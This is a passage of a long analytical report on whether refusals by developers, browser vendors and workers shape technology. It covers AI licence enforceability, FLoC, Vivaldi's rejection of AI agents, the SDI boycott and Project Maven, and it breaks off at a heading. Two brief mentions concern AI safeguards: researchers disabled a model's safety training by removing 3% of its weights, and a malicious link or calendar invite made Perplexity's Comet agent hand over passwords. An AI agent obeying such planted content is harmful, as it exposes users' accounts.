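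*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of models and applications under permissive licences. It found that 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text, which these licences require. When a model supplied both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. The audit doesn't cover use restrictions, but it strengthens the case that many developers drop terms out of carelessness rather than objection, since they also drop terms that wouldn't burden them.

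Large companies have also omitted credits or licence files when releasing models built on other developers' work. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that in March 2026 the coding-agent company Cursor released a model built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it. Days later, the Japanese company Rakuten released a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting DeepSeek's MIT licence file.

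Finding a forbidden use is harder than finding a missing notice. A program that scans public code can detect that an application contains a certain model, but not what customers do with the application. According to McDuff and colleagues, tools for tracking compliance with use restrictions are "severely lacking", and small organisations would struggle most to find breaches. They suggest complaint systems and ways of marking models or their output so that makers can recognise them. Neither would reveal much about an agent that sorts files inside a company. Safeguards trained into a model are a poor substitute once anyone can download it, because researchers have disabled such safeguards by removing 3% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

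### Whether a court would enforce a model's terms

Supporters of RAIL assumed that developers own their models much as they own other software. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think this is probably wrong. American copyright law protects only works with a human author. People choose a model's training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. The weights may also count as a procedure or method of operation, which the Copyright Act excludes from protection.

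Copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, although people can't read that either. But Henderson and Lemley argue that object code is a translation of a program somebody wrote, and model weights are not. They also argue that a company couldn't protect its model as a collection of training data, because most of the data belongs to other people and taking everything available on the internet involves too little creative selection. The company probably owns the program that runs the model, but users can run the same weights with a different program.

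Without copyright, a model maker has to rely mainly on contract law. Contract law may bind someone who clicked "accept" on the official download page. But people often upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and whoever downloads one of those copies hasn't agreed to the original terms.

Copyright law can also override a contract that would create rights the law withholds. Appeals courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, even though the buyer had signed nothing. In 2022 another court refused to let the lyrics site Genius use its terms of service to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius did not own.

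Henderson and Lemley think some restrictions may be enforceable. They expect bans on building rival models to fare worst, because these come closest to an attempt to control copying. A specific ban on impersonating real people has a better chance, at least against someone who accepted it, because it protects an interest that has little to do with copyright. They conclude that governments should restrict harmful uses by law and that nobody should assume the licences are enforceable until a court has tested them.

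At the end of 2024, no model maker was known to have sued to enforce terms on responsible use, although there had been obvious opportunities. People used versions of Stable Diffusion to create sexual images of real people without their consent, which its terms forbid. The San Francisco City Attorney eventually sued the operators of websites that offered this, but no model maker did. In 2023, Meta tried to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model from the internet, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested its demands.

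Companies of Meta's size can afford to enforce their licences in court, but Henderson and Lemley suggest that these companies are afraid of winning. Many train their models on material from other people's websites, sometimes in breach of those sites' terms, so a precedent that strengthened such terms could be used against them. Small developers seldom have this conflict of interest, but few can afford to sue.

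*Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* (National Law Review) reports on a lawsuit by programmers over AI code generators trained on open-source software. The court dismissed their claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act but let them pursue claims that the defendants had broken open-source licences, without deciding whether those claims were right. *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (Proskauer, 2025) describes a dispute over a private data licence. Fastcase, a legal publisher, alleges that Alexi broke their licence by using its database to train and run a competing AI research service. Alexi denies any breach and reads the licence more broadly. A licence like Fastcase's, agreed with a known customer, is easier to enforce than one attached to a model on Hugging Face, whose author may not know who uses the model or have a contract with them.

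### Llama's military clause

Meta's rules for Llama prohibited military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on a Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but the company had no way to take back weights that anyone had been able to copy. A few days later, it announced that American defence and intelligence agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama for national security work.

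The clause had not stopped users who ignored it. It may have kept law-abiding American contractors away from Llama 2 and its successors for about 15 months, though they could use other models. The restriction then ended because Meta changed its mind. The episode is weak evidence of small developers' motives, since they don't have Meta's commercial interest in government customers. But they would have at least as much trouble stopping a foreign army.

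Restrictions can become stronger when a legislature adopts them. Henderson and Lemley describe California's AI Transparency Act, which requires the companies it covers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content. A covered company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the labelling working. If it learns that a licensee has disabled the labelling, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the law itself, so it should hold even if the model has no copyright.

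This outcome is on the fourth rung of the ladder, but Henderson and Lemley do not attribute it to earlier refusals by developers. Lawmakers had their own reasons to want AI-generated content labelled, and contracts were a familiar way to pass duties down a supply chain.

### One agent under several sets of terms

Suppose the freelance developer in the earlier example builds the letting agency's screening agent from an open-weight model, an MIT-licensed harness, and a hosted credit-check service accessed through an account in the agency's name. The model's licence forbids rejecting anyone for housing without human review, but the agency runs the agent on its own computers and lets it reject applicants automatically.

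The table shows whom the terms bind, depending on whether copyright protects the model's weights.

| Part of the agent | If copyright protects the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model from the official page, where the developer accepted the terms | The developer and the agency both need the maker's permission | The terms may bind the developer by contract; they bind the agency only if it agreed to them too |
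| Model from a copy that a stranger relabelled Apache 2.0 | Both may be infringing, even if they never saw the restriction | Neither has agreed to the restriction |
| Harness under the MIT licence | Anyone who passes it on must keep the notice; the agency may use it for any purpose | The same |
| Hosted credit checks | The agency must follow the terms of its account | The same |

The first row may overstate the model maker's power even if weights do have copyright. A court could treat the housing clause as a promise, as one did in the Blizzard case, and a promise would bind only the people who made it. If the developer ran the model on her own server and the agency just sent it applications, the agency wouldn't be copying the model, so only the agency's own contracts could restrict what it did.

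The model maker would also have to discover the breach. A rejected applicant might receive a short email that didn't mention AI. Even an applicant who learned which model was used would usually have no claim under its licence, unless the licence contained something like the Hippocratic License's clause for victims. Housing and discrimination law might offer a better claim, and it would apply whichever model the agency used.

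The credit-check service has the most practical control because it knows who its customer is and can close the account without going to court. OpenAI used the same power in January 2024, when a political group built a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips and OpenAI banned the developer's account for breaking its rules. But the credit-check service sees only requests for credit records, so it may not know that software makes the final decision. The agency could also probably buy the same records from a competitor.

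The harness's developer gave up any say over its use by choosing the MIT licence. The Hippocratic License would have avoided the doubts about whether copyright covers model weights, because copyright does protect code that a person wrote. If a coding agent wrote most of the harness, however, the developer may own very little of it. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without human creative input. The agency using the harness could also switch to one of the many without such a restriction.

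## Whether a small vendor's decision to leave a feature out spreads

Unlike a use restriction, a vendor's decision to leave a feature out of its own product doesn't need a court to enforce it. But the decision has influence beyond that product only if other vendors copy it, or if the feature can't succeed without the vendors that refused to include it.

Browsers are a good test because their small makers have refused contested features several times. Roughly two-thirds of the world's browser users use Google's Chrome. Brave and Vivaldi, two of the small vendors that most often object to Google's plans, build their browsers on Chromium, the open-source project that Chrome is also built on. To refuse a feature, they usually have to remove or disable code that Google wrote.

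### FLoC and what replaced it

Advertisers have long followed people around the web with third-party cookies. A cookie is a small identifier that a website stores in the browser, and a third-party cookie belongs to some other company, such as one whose adverts appear on the page. If that company has adverts on thousands of sites, it can link a person's visits into a profile. By 2021 several browsers blocked these cookies, and Google planned to remove them from Chrome. It proposed a replacement named Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC, which moved the profiling into the browser:

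1. Chrome analysed the user's browsing history on the user's own computer.
2. It assigned the user to a cohort of a few thousand people with similar habits, all of whom shared one identification number.
3. Websites could ask for that number and choose adverts to suit the cohort.

Google argued that nobody outside the user's computer would see the browsing history. Vivaldi, a Norwegian browser maker, replied that the cohort number could reveal a great deal. If most buyers of a certain medical product belonged to the same cohort, an advertiser could guess that another member had the same illness. A site would learn a person's cohort on their first visit, whereas a cookie company knew only about visits to sites that carried its adverts. Vivaldi also feared that a dictatorship could work out which cohorts dissidents tended to belong to.

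DuckDuckGo, a search company, was the first to refuse Google's FLoC, updating its Chrome extension to block it in April 2021. Brave followed within days and Vivaldi a day after that, according to Neowin's *Vivaldi and Brave web browsers come out against Google's FLoC*. Vivaldi could refuse with little effort because FLoC relied on hidden settings that Vivaldi had not switched on and had to contact Google's servers, which Vivaldi did not allow. 9to5Google's *Brave and Vivaldi browsers won’t adopt FLoC, calling Google’s initiative ‘privacy-invasive’* predicted that Google would probably adopt the technology anyway and that millions of people would use it.

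That prediction was wrong. On 25 January 2022, nine months after the refusals, Google replaced FLoC with a proposal called Topics. Goel (2022), in *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox*, credited "widespread community feedback" from the trials.

The small browsers were only part of that community. AdExchanger's *Meet Topics API, Google’s Latest Addition To The Privacy Sandbox* reports that the decision rested largely on reactions during the trials. The advertising company Criteo, for example, had tested FLoC and found that it could still track people between sites by watching how their cohorts changed over time. IAPP's *Google changes plans to replace third-party cookies* (2022) cites a Financial Times report that Google acted on feedback from the advertising industry. Legal pressure may also have played a part. Google had not been able to test FLoC in Europe because of doubts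 about data protection law, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was supervising its plans for cookies, and American states were suing it over its advertising business.

Makers of larger browsers were not interested either. Microsoft took no public position on FLoC in April 2021 but did not turn it on in Edge. *Microsoft, Vivaldi, Mozilla, and Brave turn down Google’s FLoC* repeats The Verge's observation that Google seemed to be the only browser maker planning to use it.

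Google would therefore probably have changed FLoC even if Brave and Vivaldi had said nothing. Their refusals may still have affected how quickly it did so and what replaced FLoC, because the replacement, Topics, answered some of their complaints. Each week Chrome chose up to five interests, such as fitness or travel, from a list of about 350 that people had checked for sensitive subjects. It shared three interests with a participating site, one from each of the past three weeks. But the browser was still profiling its user, and Brave complained that Google still decided what was sensitive. gHacks' *Google drops FLoC and announces Topics as the future cookie-less advertising system* quotes a statement in which Brave described the whole effort as a way to make "the least private browser slightly less bad".

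Topics didn't last. Google repeatedly delayed removing third-party cookies, partly because of the British regulator, and announced in July 2024 that it would keep them (Fortune, 2024). Advertisers then had little reason to learn a new system. On 17 October 2025 Google said it would retire Topics and nine related technologies, citing "low levels of adoption" (PPC Land). In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, the notice of the change, Chrome's developers said Topics was used on 13% of page loads and expected that share to fall because cookies would remain. They added that no other browser engine had signalled interest.

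FLoC reaches the second rung of the ladder of outcomes because Google withdrew it. It doesn't reach the third because companies kept profiling people's browsing in Chrome, and Vivaldi had wanted to end such profiling altogether. The companies used third-party cookies, which single out individual browsers, whereas FLoC described groups of thousands.

### A check on browsers, dropped within months

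Small vendors had a better claim to success in 2023. Engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity to help websites detect bots and fraud. It would have let a website ask for proof that a visitor was using a genuine browser on an unmodified device. The browser would have passed the request to an attester, such as the company behind the device's operating system, which would have checked the device and signed a token. The website would then have decided whether to trust the token.

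Critics expected websites to turn away any browser the attester didn't recognise. That would have seriously threatened Vivaldi and Brave, which would have needed approval from a larger competitor or its partners. Both opposed the plan, as did Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Google's engineers had considered withholding the token from a small proportion of visits so that no website could rely on always receiving one, but this did not satisfy the critics. In November 2023 Google dropped the proposal in favour of a narrower check for video and audio embedded in Android apps.

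Apple had introduced a similar system, Private Access Tokens, in 2022, which attracted much less opposition, and Apple kept it. This is roughly the comparison the counterfactual test calls for, and it suggests that opposition influenced Google's decision. The match is imperfect because Safari has far fewer users than Chrome, and a check in Safari was less likely to become a condition of using the web. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the small vendors' refusals from the effect of Mozilla's, or of the anger of thousands of ordinary programmers.

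### Two refusals that failed

Mozilla had lost a similar dispute in 2014. Film companies wanted browsers to play video that viewers couldn't copy. A proposed standard, Encrypted Media Extensions, would let a website send scrambled video to the browser, where a closed program would unscramble it. Mozilla objected because users could not inspect or change that program.

Google and Microsoft had already built the system into their browsers, and services such as Netflix were moving to it. In May 2014 Mozilla announced that Firefox would support it too, because otherwise its users would have to open another browser to watch films. To limit the damage, Firefox ran the closed program, which Adobe supplied, inside an open-source container that restricted what it could access, and let users turn it off. Mozilla had several hundred million users at the time, far more than Vivaldi has ever had, and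 still could not keep the system out of Firefox.

The dispute over browser extensions shows how much Chromium browsers depend on Google. Chrome's older extension system, Manifest V2, let an ad blocker examine each request a page made and decide whether to stop it. Its replacement, Manifest V3, mostly requires the blocker to give Chrome a list of rules in advance. Google said the change improved security and speed, while the developers of some blockers said it weakened their programs. TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (June 2026) linked to a report that the popular blocker uBlock Origin had only weeks left in Chrome.

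Vivaldi said it would keep the old system for as long as the code remained in Chromium, and Brave committed to keeping a few well-known blockers working. Once Google deletes the code, a small company has to maintain it alone and check it against every later change to Chromium, which is much harder than leaving FLoC switched off. Both companies also build their own blockers into the browser, where the extension rules don't apply. This protects their own users but not people who stay with Chrome.

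Firefox, which has its own engine, kept the older blocking method, but its share of desktop browsing still fell from 5.88% in May 2025 to 3.79% in May 2026, according to TechSpot. Firefox might have lost more users without the feature, but Google clearly did not have to fear a large move to Firefox.

### Who needs whom

In each of these disputes, the result depended on who would lose most if one browser lacked the feature. The size of the vendor refusing often matters less than the kind of feature it refuses to add.

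Suppose two-thirds of a news site's visitors use Chrome and one in a thousand uses Vivaldi. A new advertising feature would earn the site another $10,000 a year if every browser had it, and would cost $4,000 to set up. Vivaldi's refusal to add it would cost the site $10 a year. If every browser except Chrome refused, the site would earn about $6,700 from the feature in the first year, $2,700 more than the setup cost, so the feature could still succeed.

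Now suppose the feature is a check, and the site wants to block every browser that can't pass it. If only Chrome supports the check, the site loses a third of its visitors and about $100,000. It will probably wait, as will other sites, and the check will go unused. Refusals by other browsers matter much more here, though Vivaldi's share of the loss is still only $300. To have an effect, a small vendor needs larger ones to refuse too, as Mozilla did alongside Vivaldi and Brave in 2023.

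Once enough websites require the feature, the pressure shifts to the browsers that lack it. A site loses little by turning away the last few browsers, but each of those browsers may lose most of its users. Mozilla faced this pressure over protected video. Refusal is most effective before a use begins, as Belfield argued about weapons research.

FLoC was closer to the advertising example, and Google could have kept it in Chrome alone, as it later kept Topics for several years. But too few advertisers and websites were willing to use it. Advertisers and websites could easily decline because cookies still worked. The important adopters of a standard may therefore be outside the industry where the refusal happens.

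A feature is hardest to stop when its developer doesn't need anyone else to adopt it. For example, Google could add a button to Chrome that summarises the page on the screen without the agreement of any website, advertiser or rival browser.

### Agents in the browser

On 28 August 2025, Vivaldi rejected AI assistants, promising not to add a chatbot, a tool for summarising pages or one that suggests how to fill in forms. Its chief executive, Jon von Tetzchner, said it would not turn "the joy of exploring into inactive spectatorship". The company argued that an assistant between the reader and the web determines what the reader sees and who makes money from it. It cited a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on ordinary search results about half as often when an AI summary appeared, which deprives publishers of visitors. It also objected to adding to online misinformation.

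Vivaldi's promise applies only "until more rigorous ways to do those things are available", and the company said it would use AI that respected intellectual property, privacy and the open web. Its list of rejected features doesn't mention agents, although the post describes them as part of the trend it opposes. Heise's *Vivaldi does not want AI agents in the browser* reported the post as a refusal of agents. Vivaldi might be able to change its policy later without contradicting the post's wording.

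So far Vivaldi has kept to its decision. On 12 November 2026, more than 14 months later, it launched Vivaldi Enterprise, which lets schools, companies and governments install and manage the browser on all their computers. *Vivaldi bets the Big Tech detox begins in the browser* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a free option for organisations that want a non-American browser without AI agents.

The developer of FocusWriter, a writing program that hides everything on the screen except the text, made a much firmer promise. GottCode's *No AI; not now, not ever* (2026) rules out ever adding an AI assistant, on ethical, environmental and sociological grounds. The developer tells users that "your words are your own", but admits being unable to protect them once they leave the program. Yarn Spinner's similar refusal, a month earlier, also came from a small company with a specialised product.

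None of the largest browser makers followed. Google brought Gemini, its AI assistant, to Chrome in more countries in June 2026 (Diaz, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome is on the way*). In August it reached Android phones across the United States, where subscribers to Google's paid AI plans also got auto browse, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks on websites and asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). Auto browse came to desktop computers in India in October (Cubbins, 2026, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*). These releases don't show how many people use the agent, and most people in the United States with Chrome on their phones don't have it because it is limited to subscribers.

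Browsers designed around agents did badly over the same period. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025 and shut it down on 9 August 2026 without releasing a version for Windows or phones. All such browsers together had less than 1% of the market, according to 极客公园's *OpenAI用1年时间证明，你并不用为AI换浏览器* (2026), an account by a Chinese technology outlet. Perplexity's Comet did better at first, reaching third place in Apple's American app store in March 2026. Within days, researchers showed that a malicious link or calendar invitation could make its agent hand over passwords and email sessions, according to Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026).

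OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains that the company moved the agent into its ChatGPT desktop app and its coding product, Codex, and offers a ChatGPT extension for Chrome, so Atlas's failure was not a victory for vendors that leave agents out. 极客公园 attributes the failure to the inconvenience of changing browsers, which means moving bookmarks, passwords and payment details, while adding an AI extension to Chrome takes two clicks. The same inconvenience discourages people who dislike agents from leaving Chrome for Vivaldi.

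Vivaldi's decision to keep agents out of its product also doesn't prevent its own users from browsing with them. The company said users may combine the browser with whatever tools they want, and Chromium browsers such as Vivaldi can generally run Chrome extensions. Someone who wants an agent in Vivaldi may be able to add one, or use a desktop agent that controls the browser from outside.

### Mozilla's off switch

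Among larger vendors, Mozilla came closest to making a concession. When Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became its chief executive, he talked about bringing AI into Firefox, and users responded angrily. One of his first decisions was to speed up work on a switch that turns off all the browser's AI features. Firefox 148 introduced it as "Block AI enhancements", according to Quabeck (2026) in *Thin Line*.

Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, writes that "almost nobody used" Firefox's option to turn AI off. In the months after its launch, about 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. They were more likely to turn off tools that generate text than older ones such as translation.

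The figures count heavily against the idea that a large public is waiting for products without AI, especially since Firefox probably attracts more sceptics than Chrome does. But they don't show that the users who left the features on like AI. Most people keep default settings, so the same users might well have left the features off if Mozilla had shipped them that way. The fiercest critics may also have left Firefox already. Enzor-DeMeo himself rejects the idea that people love AI, citing a 2026 Pew survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

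Mozilla acted because of its own users and, Enzor-DeMeo says, because he was tired of seeing AI everywhere. He doesn't mention Vivaldi. The switch puts the users' protest on the second rung because Mozilla changed its product, but it did not change the default for anyone. Mozilla has continued to add AI, and its plans in June 2026 included a feature for asking a chatbot questions aloud. By September, Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* (2026) presented the choice as an attraction.

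### What abstention achieves alone

A vendor that leaves a feature out gives users a choice even if its rivals don't follow. People who want a browser without a built-in assistant can get one today, and don't need to find a setting that turns the assistant off or trust that the setting will still be there after the next update. The benefit is small because it reaches only people willing to switch. Organisations need it less, since their administrators can already turn off AI features in Chrome.

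A second possible benefit of refusing agents is influence on competitors, who would notice if a vendor gained many customers afterward. It is hard to tell whether Vivaldi gained any, partly because it deliberately doesn't track how people use its products. Google and Mozilla can measure how their own users use AI features, and Mozilla's 1% figure probably influences them more than anything at Vivaldi.

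Abstainers can also show that a product can survive without agents. Vivaldi belongs to its employees and has no outside investors, so nobody presses it to follow trends, and it can survive on a tiny share of the market. Its enterprise version is a better commercial test because Vivaldi plans to sell support for it. When Rijo wrote about the launch, the company had not published prices or named a customer. FocusWriter is free, so its survival depends on one developer's willingness to continue.

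These benefits could set off a chain like the one Granovetter described, in which each refusal makes the next one easier. This may already be happening among small products. But the vendors whose decisions matter most have the strongest commercial reasons to add agents, and presumably a great many others would have to refuse before they did.

### Agent features that need a shared standard

Small vendors probably have more influence over agents where the technology depends on cooperation. The table lists what each main feature needs.

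| Agent feature | Whose cooperation it needs | What refusals by small vendors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising an open page | Nobody's | Nothing outside their own products |
| Clicking and typing on a website | Nobody's, unless the site turns agents away | Nothing outside their own products |
| Tools that a website offers to an agent | Websites and browsers | Slow adoption, though agents can go on clicking |
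| Connectors under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Makers of harnesses and servers | Leave gaps until someone else writes a connector |
| Signed proof of an agent's identity | Agents and websites | Make it costly for websites to demand the proof |
| Payments tied to a user's approval | Card networks, sellers and agents | Little, because large companies control the networks |

The third row refers to proposals such as WebMCP, from engineers at Google and Microsoft. At present, a browser agent usually has to read a page and work out which button to press. With WebMCP, a shop could offer functions that the agent calls directly to search the stock or fill a basket. Small browsers could decline to support this, but that would only make agents slower and more prone to mistakes, not stop them. It might also make agents more dangerous, since they could press the wrong button.

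The small developers who write most MCP servers could in theory refuse as a group to support a protocol change, such as one that let agents spend money without asking. But thousands of strangers would have to coordinate, and the owner of a popular service could still support the change in its own official connector.

Signed identity most resembles Web Environment Integrity. At the end of 2025, a website that demanded signatures would have turned away all but one of the agents in the AI Agent Index. While so few agents sign, the makers of small agents and browsers can still argue about who issues the signatures and whether an independent developer can get one. If the big shops and banks require a signature from a short list of approved companies, small developers will face the choice Mozilla faced in 2014, but they will have far fewer users to bargain with.

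## Whether worker protests and public pledges last

Worker protests and public pledges depend on people, who change jobs, need money and report to managers who want something else. A browser maker, by contrast, can keep an agent out of its product for as long as it controls the code. The longest records of protests and pledges come from military research, beginning with a boycott by American scientists in the 1980s.

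### The boycott of Star Wars research

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed Star Wars. In 1985 it began recruiting university researchers, and scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded by circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", which Thomsen (2018) reproduces in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*.

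They believed that no system could reliably protect the population from a Soviet attack, and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race. They also feared that secrecy would spread into university laboratories, and that accepting the money would lend their universities' names to the programme while it was seeking support in Congress. Physics Today reported that James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, had told university researchers that their participation would add prestige and "influence the Congress to be more generous".

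By May 1986 the pledge had 6,500 signatures, 3,700 from university faculty and 2,800 from graduate students. The organisers said 57% of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments had signed (Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). Most of Princeton's physicists and mathematicians had signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. Kogut, an organiser, later counted nearly 7,000 signatories, including 21 Nobel laureates (*Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*). Opposition to SDI was also common in the wider profession. Physics Today (1986) described a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, who opposed SDI by nearly two to one.

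The boycott still did not leave the programme short of researchers. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the office dealing with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them, or about 300. If every proposal was good enough to fund, the boycott would have had to remove more than 90% of them before the office ran short. Ionson added that most signatories worked in fields unrelated to missile defence, so many of them would never have sought the money anyway. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who spoke for the campaign, thought the pledge would have some effect but conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

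Some critics of SDI also opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining research or pressuring colleagues.

### A resignation with reasons attached

David Parnas, a computer scientist, had worked on military software for years and had no general objection to weapons research. On 28 June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on computers for managing a battle, and submitted eight short essays explaining why. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust SDI's software.

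His argument starts from how engineers come to trust other products. In an analogue device, such as a simple amplifier, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test a limited number of cases and rely on mathematics for the ones in between. In software, changing one value can send a program down an entirely different path, and there are far too many possible states to test them all. Computer chips also have many states, but they consist of small units repeated many times, and engineers can check each unit thoroughly.

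Programmers work around the problem by testing software in realistic conditions and fixing it in use. Parnas recalled that the military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to do this. SDI's programmers could do neither, because the first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would end before anyone could correct a mistake. They would also have to write the program without knowing how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave, or which of their own sensors and computers would still be working.

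Parnas was the first scientist known to have quit after being hired by the SDI office, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. Some fellow members thought he had been hasty, since the panel existed to find such problems and try to solve them. In December he repeated his case to a congressional committee, saying the country could never have confidence in the software (Gordon 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). The Pentagon could easily replace him on the panel, but it would still have to answer his argument. In Hirschman's terms, he used both exit (quitting) and voice (objecting), and his objection was unusually informative.

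### What happened to the money

The signatories hoped to persuade Congress to stop supporting SDI. The table shows how much of each request Congress granted, using figures from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-12*.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
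| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |

In October 1986, five months after the organisers announced their totals, Congress passed the 1987 budget and cut the programme's funding request more deeply than it had cut the previous two. The programme's director, James Abrahamson, had testified that losing even $1 billion that year would have "a major, major impact" (Physics Today). The timing of the cut is consistent with the pledge having had some influence.

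But Congress had cut the 1985 request by 22% before the pledge existed, and there are other explanations for the larger cuts. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, found that administrations kept asking for unrealistic sums. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, credited technical studies by respected experts with turning members of Congress against the programme. Lakoff and York's *A Shield in Space* (1989) emphasised politics. Reagan had launched SDI without consulting his cabinet or congressional leaders, so few others had a stake in it, and it became vulnerable as his popularity fell and his term neared its end.

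Even after the cuts, SDI's appropriation rose each year, and it more than doubled between 1985 and 1987. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave the programme the narrower task of stopping limited strikes, and in 1993 the Clinton administration announced the end of the Star Wars era and renamed the organisation. By then the government had spent $30.4 billion. The Missile Defense Agency put total spending through fiscal 2012 at $149.5 billion.

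The pledge reached the first rung on the ladder of outcomes, because the signatories changed what work they would accept. It may have contributed to the cuts in Congress, but nobody has separated its effect from other influences. Missile defence research as a whole continued after both the pledge and the Soviet Union had ended.

### Project Maven, 2018 to 2026

Google's employees had a better chance of changing a decision because their own employer was making it. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Many of Google's staff learned in March 2018, partly from news reports, that their company was a contractor. They wrote in a letter that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked the company to cancel the project. They also wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (In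 These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*).

More than 4,000 employees signed, and several resigned, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI Principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. The protest very probably caused both decisions, since Google had taken the work willingly and had no other obvious reason to give it up three months after the news broke. The staff did not get everything they asked for. Google served out the contract, and its ban covered weapons rather than all warfare technology.

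The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and the system now belongs to Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons ban from its principles, about six years and eight months after adopting it. The ban lasted longer than many protesters' victories. In April 2026 the company agreed to supply AI for classified military work. The table gives the protest's score at each date.

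| Date | Google's conduct | The Pentagon's use of Maven | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Promised to leave and banned weapons work | Continued with Google | Second, but only as a promise |
| 2019 | Let the contract expire | Continued with other contractors | Second |
| February 2025 | Dropped the weapons ban | Continued | Second, much weakened |
| April 2026 | Accepted classified military work | In use in a war | First |

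Google wrote the ban itself, so it could remove it without anyone else's consent. Hollywood's writers got a more secure promise in 2023, when their union went on strike from May to September and won a contract with protections against the studios' use of AI. An employer can't rewrite such a contract alone, although the union has to bargain again when it expires.

### GitHub, Nimbus and an Israeli intelligence unit

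Weeks after Chef gave up its immigration contracts, GitHub employees demanded that their company do the same. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts the code of many open-source projects and had sold ICE a licence for its software. In October 2019 its chief executive, Nat Friedman, told staff that the licence was worth about $200,000 and was not financially important to the company. He promised $500,000 to charities that helped immigrants but refused to cancel the sale. Some employees resigned, and in December open-source maintainers published their own letter, but GitHub kept the contract.

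Chef and GitHub both had small contracts with the same agency and faced angry staff in the same autumn, so the value of the contract can't by itself explain why Chef gave in. One likely difference is that GitHub's parent company sold far more to the government. Cancelling one small sale would have invited the same demand about larger ones. The maintainers could have threatened to move their projects elsewhere, but most of them would have lost contributors and users by doing so.

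The Israeli government included terms in Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, to prevent the companies from withdrawing. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* attributes the failure of protests against Nimbus, which resembled the Maven campaign, to these terms and to Google's business interests. The terms are probably only part of the explanation, since Google also rejected the protesters' central claim, maintaining that Nimbus was not for military workloads. But they do rule out a withdrawal that a sympathetic manager might otherwise have offered. Google left Maven when its contract ended, and workers who want it to leave Nimbus the same way have to keep up the pressure until that contract expires.

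Workers at Microsoft had more success. Hossam Nasr, an engineer there, helped found No Azure for Apartheid, a group named after the company's cloud service. Microsoft fired him the day after he organised a vigil for Palestinians on its campus in October 2024, according to In These Times. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians.

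Microsoft's concession covered only certain services for one Israeli military unit. The company continued other work for Israel, and the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon. The newspaper's evidence was probably decisive, since workers had protested for more than a year without a comparable concession. But the evidence was effective partly because Microsoft already had a rule against the practice it exposed. The workers could demand that the company follow its own terms, which is easier than demanding new ones.

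### The attempt to stop Google's Pentagon contract

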